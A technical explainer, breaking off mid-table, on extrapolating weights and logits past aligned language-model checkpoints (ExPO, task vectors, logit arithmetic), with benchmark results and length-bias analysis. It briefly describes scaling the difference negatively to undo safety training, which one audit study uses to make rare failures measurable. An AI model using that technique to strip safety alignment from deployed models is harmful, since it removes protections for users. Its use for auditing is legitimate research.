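# Extrapolating weights and logits past an aligned checkpoint

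## Checkpoints, weights, logits and the difference that tuning makes

Extrapolating past an aligned checkpoint is a way to strengthen the effect of alignment training on a language model without more training. Alignment training means the late stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or reason to a correct answer. If a developer keeps a copy of the model from before and after such a stage, they can subtract the earlier copy from the later one. Adding this difference once to the earlier copy gives back the later one. Adding it one and a half times, or twice, gives a model that nobody trained, which sometimes scores better than the trained model and sometimes writes gibberish.

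### Weights and logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates what the next token will be. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment in training.

To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through its weights and produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, define them as the final unnormalized scores, which means that they can be any size, positive or negative, and need not add up to anything. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

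p(u | h) = exp(s(u | h)) / Σᵥ exp(s(v | h))

Here h is the text so far, u is a candidate token, s is its logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7.

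### From pretraining to an aligned checkpoint

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but bad at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training, reinforcement learning, or both follow.

Most companies publish only the last checkpoint, or the last and the base. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoints from every stage of training, so anyone can compute the differences between them. They pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. These later stages also use far less data. For the 7B reasoning model,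 SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples and preference training used about 200,000 pairs of answers (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026).

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. Next, people compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, to their choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between the scores:

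P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model and checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

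The order of training stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 ran SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a last alignment stage, and one Olmo 3 variant goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning. "Start checkpoint" therefore means the model just before the step whose effect someone wants to enlarge. This is often an SFT model, and the choice determines what the difference contains. For instance, the SFT stage of Olmo 3's chat model began from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so subtracting the base model from the finished chat model would include the effects of a good deal of reasoning training along with the chat training.

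### Why the aligned checkpoint stays close to the start

A reward model is only a fitted guess at what people like, and it is reliable only on text resembling the answers people compared. Push a language model hard enough towards high scores and it will find answers that score well and are bad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it over-optimization when a model learns so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops. The standard guard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the start checkpoint, so that training maximizes

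average reward − β × KL(model in training ‖ start checkpoint)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the model in training, take the log-probability of each under that model, subtract its log-probability under the start checkpoint, and average the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 3 nats means the model's typical answer is about 20 times (e³) as probable as it was at the start. The coefficient β sets how much each nat lowers the training objective. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers, so that it doesn't settle on a single high-scoring one.

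This objective has an exact solution, which matters for much of what follows. The best possible model takes the start checkpoint's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation recovers the reward from the two models:

r(x, y) = β × log [ p_aligned(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

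Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the extra term and leaves the scaled log-ratio, which is the implicit reward. If training reached its optimum, the gap between the two checkpoints' log-probabilities is the training reward, up to scale. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the gap only approximates that reward.

The KL penalty is no longer universal. DAPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, omits it, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) notes, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without one. Even without it, reinforcement learning seems to keep a model fairly close to its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, RL favours those nearest the original model in KL, whereas SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's smaller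 loss of old abilities to training on the model's own fresh answers rather than to the KL term.

KL measures how close two models' outputs are, but models with similar outputs could in principle have quite different weights. In preference training, the weights turn out to be close as well. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the distances between the weights of three checkpoints of Zephyr, a 7B model. The distance was 0.988 from the base model to the SFT model, and 0.036 from the SFT model to the DPO model, about 28 times shorter. The paper attributes the small change in the second step to the KL term, small learning rates and short runs of about 400 to 500 steps.

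### One formula for both kinds of difference

The weight difference is the aligned weights minus the start weights, parameter by parameter. The logit difference is the tuned model's logits minus the untuned model's, for every candidate next token, given the same preceding text. Write θ for weights and s for logits, with 0 marking the start checkpoint and 1 the aligned one. Both extrapolations then have the same form, start + λ × difference:

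θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ (θ₁ − θ₀)

s(λ) = s₀ + λ (s₁ − s₀)

The multiple λ is a position on a line through the two checkpoints.

```
             reversal          interpolation        extrapolation
<-----|--------------------|--------------------|--------------------|---->  λ
     -1                    0                    1                    2
                         start               aligned
                       checkpoint           checkpoint
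```

To see how the positions affect logits, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the user has asked for something slightly risky. The start checkpoint gives "Sure" a logit of 2, "Sorry" 1 and "The" 0. Safety training lowers "Sure" to 1, raises "Sorry" to 2 and leaves "The" at 0.

| Next token | Logit difference | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | −1 | 90.9% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% |
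| Sorry | +1 | 4.5% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 90.9% |
| The | 0 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |

Each step to the right multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by the same factor, e² or about 7.4. The probability of "The" halves between λ = 1 and λ = 2, although training did not change its logit, because "Sorry" now has most of the total probability.

Extrapolating weights and extrapolating logits generally give the same result only at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Each layer of a network multiplies its weights by the previous layer's output, and if both change in proportion to λ, their product contains a λ² term. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found this term negligible over the course of reinforcement learning runs, but it grows faster than the other terms as λ rises. Extrapolating weights produces an ordinary model that takes no more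 compute to run than the original, but both checkpoints must have the same architecture. Extrapolating logits requires running two models for every token, though they need to share only a vocabulary.

Papers in this area define the multiple in incompatible ways. Zheng and colleagues call the weight version ExPO (for model extrapolation) and count from the aligned checkpoint, so their α of 0.3 is a λ of 1.3. Wang and colleagues extend the line through two steps of one training run and report an extrapolation ratio, which equals λ. Using steps 0 and 300 to predict step 900, for example, gives a ratio of 3. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) enlarges logit differences to recover facts planted in a model by fine-tuning, and counts from the tuned model as ExPO does. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer,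 Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents an audit method that undoes safety training to make rare failures common enough to count. Its α increases in the opposite direction, as the model moves back past the base.

| Work | Its symbol | At the start checkpoint | At the aligned checkpoint | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (ExPO) | α | −1 | 0 | α = λ − 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | α for logits, β for weights | 0 | 1 | α = β = λ |
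| Brzozowski and colleagues | β | −1 | 0 | β = λ − 1 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | α | 0 | −1 | α = −λ |

None of these is the β of the KL penalty, which is a price and not a position.

A value of λ also can't be carried from one model to another, because one unit is the distance covered by that model's training. λ = 2 after a light fine-tune may be a smaller change than λ = 1.1 after a heavy one. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore compare fine-tunes by their KL divergence from the base model, in nats. Across six fine-tunes of one base model, tested on the same prompt and the same kind of failure, failure rates were roughly the same at the same KL divergence.

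### Where the idea came from

Weight extrapolation grew out of weight averaging. In the late 2010s, researchers working on image classifiers and other networks found that they could often move from one trained network's weights to another's without passing through networks that performed badly. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues reported in *Model soups* that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model improves accuracy without making the model slower to run. Averaging keeps λ between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues tested this range for several preference-trained language models and found that the blended models wrote fluently and scored between the two endpoints, with scores rising as λ increased. ExPO continues along the same line past λ = 1.

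*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights a task vector and shows that such vectors can be scaled, added or subtracted. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. These operations are now standard in model merging, though *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the analogy with ordinary vector addition is loose, because networks are nonlinear and combined changes can interact in ways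 that the sum does not predict.

The logit version was developed separately by people trying to control text as a model generates it. They added the logits of an "expert", a model tuned towards the wanted behaviour, and subtracted those of an "anti-expert", which could be an untuned copy or one tuned towards unwanted behaviour. Brzozowski and colleagues trace this arithmetic from DExperts in 2021 through contrastive decoding to recent audits of fine-tuned models, as different communities rediscovered and renamed it.

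### More of what?

Subtracting two checkpoints is attractive because it avoids the cost of preference labels and the many processors needed for training. A developer still has to try several values of λ and score the results, but that only requires running the model.

The difference includes everything the training step changed, wanted or not. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Zheng and colleagues used for their experiments, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. A model trained on those pairs learns about both quality and length, and multiplying the difference amplifies both effects. Extrapolating may therefore improve behaviour, or it may just produce more of whatever the labelers rewarded.

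Some results point to the less flattering answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that lost much of its skill at answering questions from a given passage after training on a judge's scores, which did not measure that skill. Blending the trained model with its parent recovered 41% of the loss on average over four benchmarks, while extrapolating past the trained model added a further loss equal to 36% of the first. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for code, blends of trained checkpoints trade correctness against efficiency. Extrapolating beyond the checkpoints mostly continues that trade-off, until it degrades at extreme settings. This can be useful to someone who knows which of the two they want, but it is different from improving the model.

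## Extrapolating weights past a preference-tuned checkpoint

Most work on extrapolating preference-tuned weights builds on ExPO. Zheng and colleagues circulated the method in 2024 and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025. They tested it on models from 2023 and 2024 and relied on automated judges, so their win rates are now mostly of historical interest. There are fewer tests on newer models, and their results are more mixed.

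### The method step by step

A developer needs the aligned checkpoint and the start checkpoint. The steps are:

1. Subtract the start weights from the aligned weights.
2. Pick a value of α, multiply the difference by it, and add the result to the aligned weights.
3. Use the new model to answer about 1,000 development prompts.
4. Score the answers with a reward model and take the average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other values of α and keep the best one.

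Zheng and colleagues took their development prompts from UltraFeedback and scored the answers with RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model.

Suppose one weight is 0.0200 in the SFT model and 0.0210 in the DPO model. With α = 0.3, ExPO adds 0.3 times the difference, 0.3 × 0.0010 = 0.0003, to the DPO value, giving 0.0213. A weight that fell from 0.0200 to 0.0190 in training falls further, to 0.0187, and a weight that did not change in training stays the same. The same α applies to every weight.

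Real changes are much smaller than this, so rounding can erase the extrapolation. In Zephyr, the model that Zheng and colleagues studied most closely, the root-mean-square change per weight during DPO was about 0.000006. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so many stored weights don't change at all. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) found that 67–79% of the stored weights in three newer DPO checkpoints were identical to those before DPO. If a weight moved by a single rounding step during DPO, an α of 0.3 moves it another three tenths of a step, and saving it in bf16 rounds it back. At α = 0.5 it may round either way.

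### Why the score might keep rising

The argument for ExPO uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a smooth curve as a straight line over a short distance. Let ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ matches human preferences. Near the start checkpoint,

ω(θ₀ + λ (θ₁ − θ₀)) ≈ ω(θ₀) + λ ∇ω(θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇ω(θ₀) lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases, and the dot product adds up these effects over the whole step. With λ = 1, the equation makes the dot product about equal to ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀), the gain from preference training. With λ = 1 + α, it becomes

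ω(θ₂) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α [ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)]

where θ₂ is the extrapolated model. If preference training raised the score by 2 points, another 30% of the step should raise it by about 0.6.

We can check this prediction against the rewards that Zheng and colleagues report. DPO raised Zephyr's average reward from 3.42 to 6.16, so an α of 0.3 should have added 0.82, but it added only 0.36. For three versions of the model with less training, the gains were between 59% and 83% of the prediction. Reward clearly does not rise linearly with α, which is why a developer has to search for the best value. If the linear approximation were exact, a larger α would always be better.

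The approximation requires the difference to be small, as it was in Zephyr. The DPO step had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.0357, compared with 0.9882 for SFT. The distance from the pretrained model to the DPO model was 0.9889, which is what Pythagoras's theorem gives for two steps at right angles, so DPO did not simply continue in the direction of SFT.

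Newer models show the same contrast in size. Shiromani found that DPO moved the weights of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 (another open model family) and Zephyr by 0.04–0.14% of their overall norm, whereas SFT moved those of Olmo 3 by 15–16%. But a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Measured by KL divergence, the DPO differences moved the models' outputs between 378 and 22,570 times as much as random changes of the same size did, compared with about 5 times for SFT. A developer therefore can't tell from the norm alone whether a difference is small enough for the straight line to hold.

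The score must also still be rising at the aligned checkpoint. The derivation above takes its gradient at the start checkpoint, so it shows only that the score rose on average between the two checkpoints. *NLSR* (2024), which uses extrapolation to repair models after harmful fine-tuning, instead takes the gradient at the aligned checkpoint and requires it to have a positive component along the difference between the two checkpoints' weights. This means the score can't already be at a local maximum. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this condition usually holds when a model has had too little training.

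Even after thorough training with a KL penalty, there is reason to expect extrapolation to raise the reward. Training converges to the point where the next small step would add as much penalty as reward, so the reward on its own is still rising there. Going further gives up some of the protection that the penalty was meant to provide.

### Replacing most of a DPO run

Zheng and colleagues tested whether extrapolation could replace training by running DPO on Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. The full run takes 478 steps, one pass over about 61,000 preference pairs. They stopped at 10, 20 and 40% of those steps and applied ExPO to each resulting model, as well as to the fully trained one.

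The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each instruction with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the model's answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The SFT model started at a length-controlled win rate of 8.7% and a raw win rate of 4.7%.

| DPO steps completed | Length-controlled win rate | With ExPO | Raw win rate | With ExPO |
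|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

A model given a fifth of the training and then extrapolated beat the fully trained one by 4 points. Raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones in every comparison, partly because the extrapolated models wrote longer answers. Zheng and colleagues also tried training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate, but neither achieved as high a reward as ExPO.

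The 40% row is hard to explain because, after extrapolation, that model scored below both the 20% and the 100% models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer training picks up more of the accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for length, and that ExPO then amplifies them. This would explain why the 20% model beat the 40% model, but not why the 100% model did. Noise may account for some of the difference, since a win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and the table shows only one training run per row.

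Full training took about 12 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Training for 20% of the steps took about 2.5 GPU hours and searching for α took about 0.5, for a total of 3. Zheng and colleagues trained on eight 80 GB A100s but could run the search on a single 24 GB card, and they say the search would need two A100s for a 70B model. Stopping early also cuts the number of preference pairs needed from 61,000 to about 12,000. Still, the nine GPU hours saved are not worth much money, and the comparison leaves out everything before DPO.

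### Twelve public models

The fully trained Zephyr model also improved, which suggested that other released models might have room to improve too. Zheng and colleagues downloaded twelve, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, and tried α values from 0.1 to 0.5. Five of the twelve came from offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of preference pairs. In iterative DPO, developers collect new answers from the model between rounds of training, and in online RLHF, a reward model scores new answers throughout training.

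The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 marks each MT-Bench answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | Preference training | Win rate | With ExPO | MT-Bench | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | Offline DPO | 10.0% | 13.6% | 6.85 | 6.87 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Offline DPO | 13.2% | 14.0% | 7.02 | 7.06 |
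| Tülu 2 7B | Offline DPO | 10.2% | 11.7% | 6.35 | 6.38 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Offline DPO | 15.5% | 17.6% | 7.00 | 7.26 |
| Tülu 2 70B | Offline DPO | 21.2% | 25.7% | 7.79 | 8.03 |
| Snorkel 7B | Iterative DPO | 24.0% | 26.4% | 7.63 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | Iterative DPO | 36.0% | 37.8% | 8.08 | 8.45 |
| Starling 7B alpha | Online RLHF | 18.3% | 19.5% | 7.82 | 7.91 |
| Starling 7B beta | Online RLHF | 25.8% | 26.4% | 8.10 | 8.18 |
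| InternLM2 1.8B | Online RLHF | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.17 | 5.26 |
| InternLM2 7B | Online RLHF | 18.3% | 22.7% | 7.72 | 7.80 |
| InternLM2 20B | Online RLHF | 24.9% | 27.2% | 8.13 | 8.26 |

The median gain is about 2 points of win rate and 0.08 on MT-Bench. Several individual gains are small enough to be noise, but a method with no effect would be unlikely to raise all twelve models' scores on both tests. Zheng and colleagues again chose α with a reward model and tested with a different judge on different prompts, so picking the best α does not by itself explain the gains. The reward model and the judge may share some biases, though, and neither is a person. ExPO also tended to worsen whatever side effects the original training had on other tasks.

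### Seven other preference algorithms

ExPO only needs two checkpoints, so it should work whatever algorithm trained the second from the first. Zheng and colleagues tested this on models that another group had trained with seven alternatives to DPO, all from the same two SFT checkpoints. Before preference training, the Mistral checkpoint had an average reward of 2.97 and the Llama 3 checkpoint had 1.93.

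| Algorithm | Mistral | With ExPO | Llama 3 | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 4.71 | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| SLiC-HF | 4.90 | 5.16 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| IPO | 4.97 | 5.44 | 4.75 | 4.86 |
| CPO | 4.86 | 5.01 | 4.04 | 4.75 |
| KTO | 3.84 | no gain | 4.48 | 4.67 |
| R-DPO | 5.53 | 5.73 | 4.25 | 4.64 |
| SimPO | 5.88 | 5.95 | 4.89 | 5.21 |

Thirteen of the fourteen models improved. The exception was the Mistral model trained with KTO, an algorithm that learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Its reward did not rise even with an α of 0.1. Training had also helped this model least, raising its reward by 0.87, while every other algorithm added at least 1.74. KTO itself is probably not the cause, since the Llama 3 model trained with it did improve, by 0.19.

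This evidence is weaker than the AlpacaEval results because Zheng and colleagues chose α on the same development prompts they used to report the rewards. Taking the best of five values on one set of prompts can produce a gain of 0.02 by luck, but this is much less likely to explain CPO's gain of 0.71 on Llama 3.

### Tests on newer models

Shiromani's experiments from October 2026 include DPO checkpoints from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Shiromani extends each difference to 1.5 times its trained size, which is an α of 0.5 and the top of the range that Zheng and colleagues tried on public models. Some runs go to twice the trained size. Shiromani tests mathematics instead of conversation, using school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder competition-style problems from MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the start checkpoint (λ = 0), after DPO (λ = 1) and at λ = 1.5.

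| DPO model | GSM8K: λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | MATH-500: λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 74 | 83 | 86 | – | – | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 83 | 87 | 87 | – | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 61 | 74 | 74 | 16 | 31 | 33 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 76 | 71 | 63 | 41 | 39 | 45 |
| Zephyr 7B | 37 | 37 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

On GSM8K, extrapolation mostly preserved or extended the changes from DPO. The three models that DPO had improved kept their gains or added to them, while Olmo 3 Instruct, which DPO had made worse, lost another 7 points. Zephyr's score barely changed under DPO but fell 13 points with extrapolation. On MATH-500, however, Olmo 3 Instruct lost 2 points under DPO and gained 6 with extrapolation. Each score comes from 150 or 200 problems, so differences of 3 or 4 points mean little.

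Before running the benchmarks, Shiromani also registered a prediction that a difference smaller than 1% of the weights' norm would keep at least half its gain when scaled to 1.5 times its trained size, and that a larger one would not. The prediction was right in all three cases on GSM8K but in only one of five on MATH-500. Most of the models could not be used to test it because the training step had not raised their scores enough. Shiromani calls the result inconclusive.

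The prompt format adds to the uncertainty. Shiromani gave the models plain worked examples without their chat format, and some extrapolated models stopped writing answers in the form the scoring program recognized. Formatting could also exaggerate the gains from extrapolation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF, rose from 45% to 68% on MATH-500 when Shiromani scaled its weight difference from the base model by 1.5. It had started below the base model's 49%, so at least some of this gain may have come from formatting.

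A step of 0.5 may be too long. Shiromani cites *Back to the Weights*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, which reports that the gains from extrapolation peak only 5% past the trained model and have faded by the time the step reaches 50%. That would leave much less to gain than the early Zephyr experiments suggested. No published test seems to have repeated the AlpacaEval comparison on models released after 2024, so it is unclear how much ExPO would improve a current model's conversational quality.

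### Combining extrapolation with merging

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, moved the idea back to SFT. They fine-tuned each of four base models on up to 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and picked the two best checkpoints from the run. They extrapolated each of these away from the base model and then averaged the two results:

θ_merged = β [θ₁ + α₁ (θ₁ − θ_base)] + (1 − β) [θ₂ + α₂ (θ₂ − θ_base)]

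Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two SFT checkpoints, and β is the share of the first in the blend. Lin and colleagues motivate the extrapolation by treating an SFT model as a mixture of the base model and an unseen stronger model. Solving for the stronger model gives the ExPO formula. But the algebra works for any two models, so it can't show that a stronger one exists.

The table shows average scores over five benchmarks for each model.

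| Base model | Best SFT checkpoint | Merging only | Extrapolation only | Extrapolation, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68.10 | 68.23 | 70.92 | 71.33 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 69.61 | 69.67 | 71.76 | 72.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.60 | 42.02 | 42.20 | 42.83 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 48.58 | 48.53 | 48.79 | 49.09 |

For the two Qwen models, extrapolation produced most of the average gain, and merging added less than a point. But the gains were narrow. Qwen2's score on GSM8K rose from 42.76 to 60.80, which accounts for more than its whole average gain, since the other four scores fell or stayed level. Most of Qwen1.5's gain came from a set of Chinese college entrance exam questions. Lin and colleagues also chose α and β using the benchmarks they report, so the true gains are probably smaller.

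Their success with SFT is surprising, because Zheng and colleagues had found that extrapolating from a pretrained model through an SFT model usually failed. Shiromani's results agree with Zheng's. Extrapolating Olmo 3's instruct SFT model with α = 0.5, a value that Lin and colleagues found best for two of their checkpoints, lowered its GSM8K score from 80% to 40%. The amount of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples, whereas Olmo 3's instruct SFT started from the SFT stage of its reasoning model, which had already used about 2.3 million.

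### Extrapolating within one fine-tuning run

Tao and colleagues used two checkpoints from a single run to avoid the long distance from the base model. They fine-tuned four chat models on small Chinese datasets in law, mathematics and logic, then extrapolated the change in weights between the checkpoints after the first and second epochs. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds and chose their settings on separate validation data. This makes theirs the most careful of the follow-up tests, although it involves no preference training.

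Extrapolation raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and improved the result in 102 of 120 runs. Tao and colleagues then added a second amplification during generation. For every token, they subtracted the fine-tuned model's logits from the extrapolated model's logits and added a multiple of the difference to the extrapolated model's logits. Together, the two techniques raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 points and helped in 117 runs.

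The weaker model in this subtraction has to be close to the stronger one. When Tao and colleagues used the original chat model instead, the result was often worse than plain fine-tuning. They argue that neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes, which cancel in the subtraction, whereas the mistakes of more distant models add up.

### Other directions and uneven steps

Some successors change which models the line connects. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) extrapolates beyond the segment between two preference-tuned models, one for realistic scenarios and one for adversarial ones. *Extra-Merge* averages pretraining checkpoints to reduce noise before extrapolating. In *RISE*, Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026) train the current model to imitate the token probabilities of an extrapolated teacher model, then extrapolate again from the updated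 model. *RISE* also connects logit and weight extrapolation, since adding logit differences is the first-order approximation to adding weight differences.

All of ExPO's results use one α for the whole model, but Zheng and colleagues suggested choosing a different value for each part. The closest test so far, *AlphaWiSE* (2026), interpolates between an older and a newer version of encoders that handle several kinds of data, such as text and sound, and learns a separate coefficient for each tensor (an array of weights). The coefficients for the large weight matrices differed from those for the small normalization and bias parameters by as much as 0.3 to 0.55 in some blocks, so a single coefficient would be a poor fit for at least some parts of the network.

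Two papers extrapolate weights in reinforcement learning runs. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) trains a small predictor to extrapolate each weight matrix. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits one main direction to the early steps and extrapolates along it. No one seems to have published a version of ExPO that sets α layer by layer for a preference-tuned language model.

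## What the difference contains, and what gets amplified with it

A weight difference can contain the labelers' mistakes and habits, such as a liking for long answers, as well as the improvements a developer wants. If w is the wanted part and b is the rest, extrapolation gives

θ(λ) = θ₀ + λw + λb

The unwanted part grows exactly as fast as the wanted part, so no value of λ can filter it out.

### How a model can surpass its labelers

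Extrapolation can still produce a model that makes fewer mistakes than the people who labeled its data, provided they were right more often than wrong, because it strengthens the preference for the answers they usually chose. Suppose labelers pick the more accurate of two answers 70% of the time, and training moves the model from even odds of picking that answer to 7 to 3, matching the labelers. Doubling the logit difference squares the factor by which the odds changed, so at λ = 2 the odds are 49 to 9, and the model picks the more accurate answer 84% of the time.

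Extrapolation amplifies habits in the same way. If labelers pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the model picks it 69% of the time at λ = 2. The last two rows of this table show what happens when the accurate answer is the shorter one, assuming that the effects of accuracy and length on the odds multiply.

| Choice | λ = 1 (same as labelers) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
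| Accurate answer over inaccurate one, equal length | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| Long answer over short one, equal accuracy | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| Short accurate answer over long inaccurate one | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| The same, if labelers preferred length 80% of the time | 37% | 25% | 17% |

When the preference for length is weaker, the extrapolated model beats its labelers even on the conflicting pairs. When the preference is stronger, each further step of extrapolation makes the model worse on those pairs, although it still improves on pairs of equal length. The same extrapolated model can therefore surpass its labelers on some questions and fall behind them on others.

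Even if the difference consists mostly of improvements, extrapolation could reach a point where only its side effects are still growing. Accuracy, for example, can't exceed 100%, but answers can keep getting longer.

### Training data sorted by length

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of contamination by deliberately adding some. They sorted the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by how much longer the preferred answer was than the rejected one, then ran DPO on Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, starting with the pairs with the largest gaps. A run that stopped after 10% of the steps had trained only on those pairs. They compared these runs with runs on randomly chosen pairs.

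The table shows average reward and average answer length in tokens on the 1,000 development prompts. Zheng and colleagues chose α using the same prompts.

| Training data | Reward | Length | Best α | Reward with ExPO | Length with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps, random | 3.59 | 262 | 8.0 | 5.82 | 541 |
| 10% of steps, sorted by length gap | 4.62 | 770 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20% of steps, random | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
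| 20% of steps, sorted by length gap | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40% of steps, random | 5.30 | 407 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 594 |
| 40% of steps, sorted by length gap | 4.90 | 671 | – | no gain | – |

After 10% of the steps, the length-biased model scored a point higher than the other model. Extrapolation then raised the length-biased model's score by only 0.07 and the other's by 2.23. A developer who chose to extrapolate from the checkpoint with the higher reward would have ended up with the worse model.

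Zheng and colleagues conclude that length bias spoils the direction of the weight difference. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two kinds of run also differed in how long their answers already were before extrapolation. After 10% of the steps, the biased model was writing 770 tokens per answer, more than the random-data model wrote even after extrapolation to nine times its trained difference. The biased model may have had little room left before longer answers stopped raising its reward.

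The random pairs also had a length bias. Extrapolation roughly doubled the length of the answers from the 10% and 20% models, and a reward model that scores longer answers higher would count some of that as improvement. Length can't account for the whole gain, because the 20% model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval also rose by 8 points.

### Longer training, higher learning rates and other optimizers

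If extrapolation only made up for too little training, more training should work equally well. Zheng and colleagues took the run with 20% of the steps and separately varied the number of epochs (passes over the data), the learning rate, and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

| Setting | Reward | Length | Best α | Reward with ExPO | Length with ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
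| Default (one epoch, AdamW) | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Two epochs | 4.93 | 338 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three epochs | 4.47 | 323 | – | no gain | – |
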